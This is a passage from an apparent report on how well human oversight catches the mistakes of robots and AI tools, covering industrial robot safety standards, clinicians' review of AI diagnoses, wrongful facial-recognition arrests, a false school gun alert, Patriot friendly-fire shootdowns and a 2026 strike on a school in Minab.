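OSHA's manual briefly describes four accidents and lists possible causes for each. In one, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signaled the robot to resume its program, and the robot struck the worker.

The robot had been standing still, but it was unsafe because a signal could start it at any moment. Pressing the emergency stop before cleaning would probably have prevented the accident, since the stop keeps the robot still until someone resets it. It would probably have been too late to press it once the arm started moving.

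Lockout protects maintenance workers better than an emergency stop, which a colleague could reset without knowing that someone was still inside the cell. With lockout, the worker disconnects the machine's energy supply and puts a personal padlock on the switch so that nobody else can turn it back on. OSHA lists the lack of lockout as a possible cause, along with poor safeguarding and the decision to service the robot in automatic mode.

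In another of the accidents, a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch while a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck the worker's hand. Lockout would have prevented this accident too. OSHA adds that switching on the power should not have made the robot move, and that the switch was too easy to trip. An emergency stop could have helped only if someone had pressed it before the power came on.

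Another worker entered a cell while its robot was running, and the back of the arm pinned the worker against a post called a "safety pole". Someone else might have limited the injury by quickly pressing the emergency stop. But stopping an arm doesn't release the person it has trapped, and its brakes may hold it in place. A gate that triggered a protective stop would have halted the robot before the worker reached the arm, and putting the post in a better place would have removed the crushing point. An OSHA presentation mentions a similar accident, in which a robot completed an automatic cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail.

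A stop control could have helped most in the fourth accident, in which a robot moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker. One possible cause OSHA lists is the lack of an enabling device, which stops the robot when the worker releases a switch. OSHA also suggests that the worker did not know the program and had a poor view. A worker who can't see the arm coming may not release the switch in time.

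These summaries are much less detailed than the NTSB's crash reports, and they do not establish which cause was decisive. But they fit the Swedish and Japanese studies that OSHA cites, which found that many robot accidents happen during installation, programming and maintenance, not during normal operation. Workers often do those tasks inside the fence, where the usual safeguards may be off. OSHA also warns that familiarity leads people to stand in dangerous places and that pressure to restart production leads them to skip steps.

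### New standards for industrial and balancing robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 was the standard's first major revision since 2011, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). Its first part covers the robot and its second covers installation. The second part now includes the rules for robots that work near people, clarifies the requirements for safety-related controls and adds requirements on cybersecurity.

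It also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that only an application can be collaborative, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece, program and surroundings. The distinction matters because a slow, light arm that is harmless holding a foam block becomes dangerous holding a knife. The 2011 edition only implied that it covered workpieces, intended use and safeguards, whereas the new one includes them explicitly, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

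The first part now divides robots into two classes. IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, describes Class 1 robots as very weak and posing no significant hazard. Their safety controls usually need to reach only performance level b, on a reliability scale from a to e. Most industrial robots fall into Class 2 and must meet higher requirements.

Neither part covers the risks of a robot that walks. In a proposal for a new standard, BSI, the British standards body, pointed out that industrial sites were already using balancing robots although no ISO safety standard dealt with them properly. The standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

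The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill that gap for robots with legs, wheels or other means of movement that "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements can still change. Novanta, which is taking part in the work, says in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. The standard will cover the robots themselves, and a second part will cover their installation. Neither will cover robots in homes.

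### The EU's rules for remote supervisors

The Machinery Regulation has specific rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which works without an operator's constant involvement. Depending on the risk, a machine such as a driverless loader must work in an enclosed area, or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both.

Where relevant, the machine must also let a supervisor check on it remotely. The supervisor may only start it, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangers that require intervention, and it must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off. Its control system must perform the safety functions even while carrying out the supervisor's commands. This resembles how Waymo's cars check an agent's advice, except that a loader's supervisor must also be able to stop the machine.

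One awkwardly drafted clause allows the supervisor to act only when they can see the machine's working area, directly or through a device, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, the clause would forbid a remote stop when the camera is broken, just when the supervisor might want one. Designers can avoid this problem by making the machine stop automatically whenever it loses the camera or the connection.

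Under the regulation, designers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This addresses Bainbridge's warning more directly than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act. However, the clause on remote supervision does not limit how many machines one person may supervise, and a supervisor who receives several alerts at once could face a backlog like the one Waymo's agents faced.

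The regulation replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, according to a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not delay this date, but it means that most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, no longer apply directly to machinery.

The European Commission must add requirements corresponding to those in the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation should therefore come to include Article 14's requirement that an overseer can stop a high-risk robot in a safe state. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

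The change need not delay protection, because Article 14 would not have applied to these machines before August 2028. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply, although the standard on human oversight is still a draft.

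## Do clinicians catch an AI system's mistakes?

A doctor checking an AI tool's reading of a scan usually has minutes to think, but it is hard to spot the few wrong readings among the many correct ones. Clinicians catch many AI errors, but they also accept wrong advice and overturn correct results, so their checks can leave patients better or worse off.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing human oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. For an overseer, the signal is an error by the AI.

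| | AI output is wrong | AI output is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer changes it | Hit | False alarm |
| Reviewer accepts it | Miss | Correct acceptance |

Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The decision threshold is how much evidence of an error the reviewer needs before changing an output. A reviewer with a low threshold catches more errors but also overturns more correct outputs, so a high hit rate alone doesn't show skill. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

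Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of errors the reviewer catches, F is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer is guessing, and a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to change anything.

Suppose an AI reads 10,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer catches half the errors but wrongly reverses 5% of the 9,900 correct readings. The reviewer corrects 50 readings but introduces 495 new errors, so the number of wrong readings rises from 100 to 545. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, review helps only if the reviewer reverses fewer than 50 correct readings, or about 0.5% of them.

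This reviewer has a d′ of about 1.6, which is far better than guessing. Raising the threshold for changing a reading would reduce the damage but would hardly make the review useful. There are 99 right readings for every wrong one, so if missing an error is as bad as spoiling a correct reading, the best policy is to change a reading only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to come from a wrong reading as from a right one. Under the usual assumption that the evidence is normally distributed, the reviewer would then fix two or three errors and spoil one or two correct readings.

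Whether review helps depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If it misread 1,000 of the 10,000 scans, the same reviewer would correct 500 errors and introduce 450 new ones. The same reviewer can therefore reduce total errors with a mediocre AI but increase them with a more accurate one.

Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and in medicine the harms are rarely equal. Missing a brain bleed can kill the patient, while a false alarm may only mean another scan. In the original example, review becomes worthwhile once leaving an error in place is about ten times as harmful as reversing a correct reading.

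### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People tend to need stronger evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect among specialists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, in which about 1% of scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers.

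False alarms were also less common in the clinic (20% versus 27%), which fits a higher threshold, although the difference could be due to chance. By the formulas above, sensitivity was also lower in the clinic (roughly 1.4 versus 1.8), so the threshold may not be the full explanation. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations, but there was no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professionals were no less affected than novices. The shift was larger when people learned after each case whether they had been right, which rarely happens in a clinic, and there were signs of publication bias. Both suggest that the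 shift in hospitals is smaller than 1.8 standard deviations.

These studies are about rare targets in images, and people may not respond to an AI's rare errors in quite the same way. But the same shift would make a clinician slow to question a tool that is nearly always right. That reluctance is sensible when a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, as the example showed, but it becomes dangerous when a miss is much more harmful.

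### What doctors do with wrong advice

Doctors also accept wrong AI advice when errors are common. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

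| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The tool was fictitious and wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures don't predict how many of an AI system's errors clinicians miss in practice.

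*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other half. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

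That average includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap averaged about 28 points across the three cases with errors. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of that gap may come from the AI helping the control group rather than from the errors harming the other group. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI. Wrong AI advice made the participants less accurate than they were with no advice.

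*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale. It doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

Clinicians can be right very often when they disagree with an AI. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists contradicted the tool on 86 occasions and were right on 76 of them. This count excludes the occasions when they accepted the tool's mistakes.

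### Explanations, warnings and training

All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The course did not fully protect them from being misled by the AI's mistakes, and because the trial had no untrained group, it is unclear whether the course helped.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they saw a score and a red, amber or green light, both from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

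The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from the effect of the lights. The lights may work less well on natural errors than on planted ones, since models that learned from similar data could make the same mistake, and the light would then show green. A general warning may help even less. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of warned participants said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others, but it is easier to report noticing errors than to correct one at the time.

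Explanations can help or mislead depending on their form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, some alone and the rest with GPT-4's advice in one of three forms.

| Form of advice | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis when its explanation was also wrong |
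|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists who got a ranked list of diagnoses were the most likely to repeat the AI's mistake, even though such a list is meant to keep doctors open to other possibilities. Step-by-step reasoning protected them from wrong answers no better than a single diagnosis did. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after adjusting for this difference. The advantage disappeared among cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in all three forms, though this analysis left out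 the cases in which the form mattered most.

### Does routine use erode skill?

Clinicians need skill of their own to judge an AI's output, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that this skill will fade. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI tools highlight possible growths on the screen.

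In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. The confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

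The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Zhou notes that the patients in the two periods differed, and that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect how many adenomas they found. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the centres' workload had almost doubled, from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, counting those done with AI.

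Later work has not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their rate before AI.

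Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) makes this explanation less convincing. Half the examination rooms at one centre had AI for three years, and detection in the other rooms didn't decline. But three years of practice could have masked a small loss.

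The fall in Poland is therefore a reason to keep measuring how well doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't prove that AI erodes their skill. None of these studies tested whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, the skill an overseer needs most.

Some health leaders doubt that every old skill is worth keeping. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong, but better technology later made open surgery unnecessary for many complications. That argument works for skills that technology has replaced, but it is weaker when a hospital still relies on the skill to catch the technology's errors.

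### Who reads first?

The order in which people and machines look at a case affects which mistakes get through.

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician reads first | The clinician records a finding, then sees the AI's and may revise it | Saves little time |
| AI reads first | The clinician starts from the AI's finding | The finding can anchor the clinician's judgement |
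| AI as second reader | The AI and a clinician read separately, and another clinician settles disagreements | Nobody looks again if both make the same mistake |
| Cases divided by confidence | The AI's score determines how many people look at a case | Confident errors get the least scrutiny |
| AI decides alone, with later audit | Staff check a sample of finished cases | The check may come too late for the patient |

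Some evidence supports having the clinician form an opinion without the AI. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, eight pathologists reviewed tissue slides with AI help, and on 19 occasions both the pathologist and the AI missed a cancer or mistook it for something less serious. These errors came from only six cases, and in four of them pathologists had made the right diagnosis when they worked without the AI.

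All six cases also had low confidence scores, which supports sending uncertain cases to an extra reader. But six cases are far too few to show that an AI's errors will always come with low confidence.

More generally, when judgements are made separately, agreement between them is evidence that they are right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares ordinary AI advice with a design that combines independent judgements from people and an AI. Advice can match the combined design only if people are good at telling right advice from wrong. In the fracture study, radiologists agreed with one another more when they used the AI, and the agreement score per examination rose from 0.52 to 0.74. This is good if they agree on the right answer, but it makes a second radiologist who uses the same tool a less independent check.

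A second reader may also be good at catching only some kinds of error. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second radiologist corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about harmless masses.

Letting the AI decide alone would save the most work, but auditing a sample of its decisions can be a slow way to find a problem. If a tool misreads 1% of scans and staff check a random 100 out of every 10,000, they will find about one error. If the error rate doubles, they will find about two, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

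The largest test of any of these designs is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the tool assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and helped them detect cancers. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that this cut the reading workload by 44%, which works out to about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2.

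*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for 105,915 women. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher detection rate didn't come with more false alarms. This is strong evidence for having radiologists and AI screen together, but it doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the AI. It also doesn't support removing radiologists, because at least one still read every scan.

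### From better detection to better health

Finding more cancers helps patients only if treatment then prevents harm. The MASAI trial therefore also measured interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly showed this. It doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, let alone deaths.

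Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised colonoscopy trials in which doctors found adenomas, polyps that can become cancer, in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. But many of the additional adenomas are tiny, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that doctors using AI also remove 11–39% more polyps that could never become cancer. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancers or deaths, so the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against these tools in 2025.

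The language-model trials are even less direct evidence about patient outcomes, because they score doctors' reasoning about written cases. A wrong first diagnosis in a written case may do no harm in a hospital, where a blood test could correct it the next morning.

### Must a clinician approve every output?

The case for having clinicians approve every AI result is that they have information the AI lacks, such as how the patient looked that morning, and make different mistakes. This can matter a lot in emergency brain scans. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI tools with radiologists who could see the tools' results. The tools missed 45 bleeds and raised 293 false alarms, or about one for every nine scans, while the radiologists missed 12 bleeds and raised 4 false alarms.

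Opponents point to tasks in which the AI is already better than the doctor. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in many fields, Vaccaro and colleagues also found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, though the combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI.

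Legal incentives may also weaken clinicians' check on AI mistakes. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that researchers found doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

Both sides can be right, because the value of a clinician's review depends on the tool. The brain-scan tools were wrong on about one scan in ten, and the radiologists were much more accurate, so dropping the review would have been reckless. Today's language models are considerably more capable than those in the 2024 trial. If they make fewer errors, a reviewer has fewer to fix and more chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

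A hospital that wants to drop routine approval should first compare the AI alone with the AI plus its own clinicians, on ordinary cases where AI errors are as frequent as in normal use. It should count both the errors clinicians catch and the correct outputs they overturn, and weight each by the harm to the patient. It should keep routine approval until the AI alone does at least as well on that measure. Even then, MASAI suggests a more cautious next step than removing people, with one reader for most cases and two for those the AI flags.

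## What makes a human check work in policing, security and war?

When police officers or soldiers act on a machine's mistake, someone may be arrested or killed before anybody looks again, whereas a clinician can often correct a wrong reading at the next examination. The machine seldom applies force itself. It suggests a name or a target, and people pass the suggestion along until someone with a weapon acts on it. These people can stop a mistake only if they have evidence that did not come from the machine, enough time to use it, a reliable way to reach whoever is about to act, and the authority to say no.

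### From a face match to an arrest

In October 2018 a thief took five watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan's state police ran a facial recognition search on a still from the shop's security video. The software compares a face with a database of photographs and lists the most similar ones. The results included an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams. The report to Detroit's police warned that a match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

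A detective then put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor. She had seen the thief only in the same video, and she picked Williams. Her choice was enough for an arrest warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his family, and he spent more than a day in custody, according to Reuters' *Face recognition vendor vows new rules after wrongful arrest in US* (2020). During questioning he held the picture of the thief beside his own face to show that they were different men. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

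Several people had a chance to stop this arrest, but none of them had any evidence against Williams apart from his resemblance to a man in a poor-quality video.

Resemblance is weak evidence when it comes from a large search, because the search is likely to find innocent people who look like the suspect. Suppose that software rates one stranger in 100,000 as a close match, and police search a database of a million people. They can expect about ten innocent lookalikes. If the thief is in the database too, each candidate has on average a one-in-eleven chance of being the right person. If he isn't, all the candidates are innocent.

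A line-up does little to distinguish a culprit from lookalikes found by facial recognition software. A witness will probably pick whoever looks most like the person they saw, and the software has already selected for that resemblance, as the digital rights group EFF points out. Police in Florida wrongly arrested Robert Dillon after a match with a similarity score of 93%, and two witnesses also picked him from a group of similar photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The score measures how alike two photographs are, not the probability of guilt.

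The errors may also affect some racial groups more than others. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition tool for the Police National Database. According to a statement by police and crime commissioners, the tool was in some circumstances more likely to produce a wrong match for black and Asian people than for white people. Gould (2026), the solicitor of a man whom British police arrested after a false match, quotes the statement in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*.

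Police forces commonly respond by forbidding arrests based only on a facial recognition match. Detroit adopted such a rule in 2019, after the search that led to Williams but before his arrest. In 2023, six Detroit officers still arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant for a carjacking that the ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group, said she "could not plausibly have committed". Police can easily satisfy the rule without independent evidence, because a line-up counts as additional evidence even when the suspect was included because of the match.

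Williams sued, and in 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed to stricter rules. Its police now need "independent and reliable evidence" linking a suspect to the crime before they can hold a line-up based on a facial recognition match, according to Biometric Update. The city also has to train officers and audit warrants since 2017 that involved facial recognition. Officers must record the quality of the photo they searched with and how many other photos of the same suspect the software failed to match. Missed photos can be a sign of a false match, because if the database holds five photos of a man and the search returns only one, the resemblance may be an accident of lighting or angle. Prosecutors and defence lawyers can see these records if the case leads to charges.

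Biometric Update reported that Detroit ran only nine searches in one year under its tighter policies. Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a false arrest, though the figure doesn't show how many useful leads the police gave up.

Rules for police searches may also fail to cover searches run by other organisations. Kimberlee Williams, who lives in Oklahoma, had never been to Maryland when a bank's investigator matched her face to footage of a fraud there. Maryland police obtained warrants without checking whether she could have been in the state, and she spent six months in jail, according to INCLO, a network of civil liberties organisations. Dillon's case also involved several organisations, and the sheriff's office that supplied his match argues that the arresting police misused it (Biometric Update, *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*). When one organisation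 runs the search and another makes the arrest, each can assume that the other is responsible for checking.

### Two people, one match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from their faces or other bodily features, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. A deployer may not take any action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. According to one of the Act's explanatory recitals, the system's operator can be one of the two, and automatically logging both verifications can be sufficient.

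The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum systems where EU or national lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Lawmakers, not police forces, therefore decide on exemptions, which can cover the agencies whose mistakes are most likely to end in an arrest or a deportation. Some flexibility may be reasonable, since a small night shift looking for an armed suspect may not have two trained examiners. But that would better justify a narrow exception for emergencies than a general one for police work.

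The Act would still forbid exempt police forces from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match. As Detroit found, such a rule does little unless it specifies what counts as other evidence.

Two checks are much weaker if both people make the same mistakes. Suppose each examiner wrongly confirms one innocent lookalike in five. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly confirm only one in 25 (4%). Now suppose half the lookalikes are easy to rule out, and each examiner wrongly confirms 2% of them, while the other half are very close, and each examiner wrongly confirms 38%. Each examiner still confirms one in five overall, but both confirm about 7%, even if their errors are independent within each half. If both always wrongly confirm the same lookalikes, the figure is 20%, the same as with one examiner.

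Requiring two examiners to check a match "separately" should stop the second from simply endorsing the first one's answer. They don't need to have different evidence, though, so both may see the same blurred still beside the same suggested face. A better design would hide the software's ranking from one examiner and mix its suggestion with other similar faces. Better still, the second person could investigate something the software cannot determine, such as where the suspect was at the time. That would probably have protected Kimberlee Williams more than having more people compare photographs.

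### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A check can also reach the right answer and still fail. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the student Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice, and had just finished a bag of crisps. The school's cameras feed Omnilert, a system that scans the images for guns and alerts staff. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the school district's and the police's account of what happened.

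| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a school safety manager and a police liaison reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrived |

Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty bag. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" he told a local television station, CNN reported.

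The three reviewers needed no more than two minutes to reach the correct decision, which should have ended the matter under the district's procedure. But the alert had gone to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Maryland's inspector general for education found that someone opening the alert this way on a phone could overlook the message cancelling it. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds, according to The Baltimore Banner.

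The principal believed that a student might have a gun, so the mistake is understandable. The district had sent the notification "for awareness purposes", and the principal was supposed to contact central security staff with any concerns, not the school's officer. By the time the report reached patrol officers, it concerned "a suspicious person with a weapon". The official timeline gives no sign that the officers knew a camera had raised the alarm or that three people had rejected it.

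A company spokesperson said that lighting and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun, but the inspector general's report attributes the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand. The report also found that the software had shown no bias, because it detects objects and does not use race as a factor. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part and asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students, a question that examining the software cannot answer.

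The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using the company's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. The district said it had already retrained administrators and police in November, but investigators could not verify its earlier training because the district supplied no attendance records. Better message design would probably help more than training. The link could show a large "cancelled" notice over the image, and the police dispatcher could call the security office before sending armed officers. Since 2023 the system has sent thousands of alerts, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, so a principal who sees only the alert has little reason to assume there is a gun.

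### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

There was time in Baltimore County to pass on the correct answer, but air defence crews may have to decide before they can get one. Patriot, a US system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can classify a target by its speed and flight path. It can fire automatically or only when its crew decides to. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

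The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The criteria for that category were broad, and the Tornado did not respond to the signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The system's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired because they believed they were the target.

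The board found that the crew had completed their training, but that the training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on the threats they were likely to meet in Iraq or on spotting false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the fuller picture of the airspace that other units had. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

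On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. US Central Command's investigation concluded that Patriot units had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Before the F/A-18 was shot down, a US F-16 pilot had fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking him, without injuring anyone.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It criticised the identification equipment and the poor sharing of information between units. It also found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so even a very low rate of misclassification was dangerous. The board recommended giving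 operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to make this possible.

These crews had the formal authority to hold fire. To use it, they had to decide within a minute, with little evidence, that the computer was wrong, and they risked their own lives if they were mistaken. A second button to press would not have given them more time or better evidence.

### The strike on a school in Minab

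On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. The fullest public account is the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school was in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. It had once been part of the base but had been separate for more than ten years. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to collect their children when the explosions began. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. It puts the total between 157 and 168, although other counts are higher.

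The United States was using the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The Decoder reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude was part of the system. This has made the strike the best-known test of human control over military AI, but the public evidence about what went wrong comes almost entirely from anonymous officials.

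Current and former officials mostly blame old intelligence for the strike on the school. In March, officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the US military appeared to have carried out the strike, probably because of an intelligence error on the target list. A US official later told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before. That finding did not reach the people who prepared the target. The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who used to work in its civilian protection office, said the list was known to be out of date and that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had stopped the office from updating it.

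Some reports also blame over-reliance on AI, along with ignored warnings, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). But former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign said people were at fault, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

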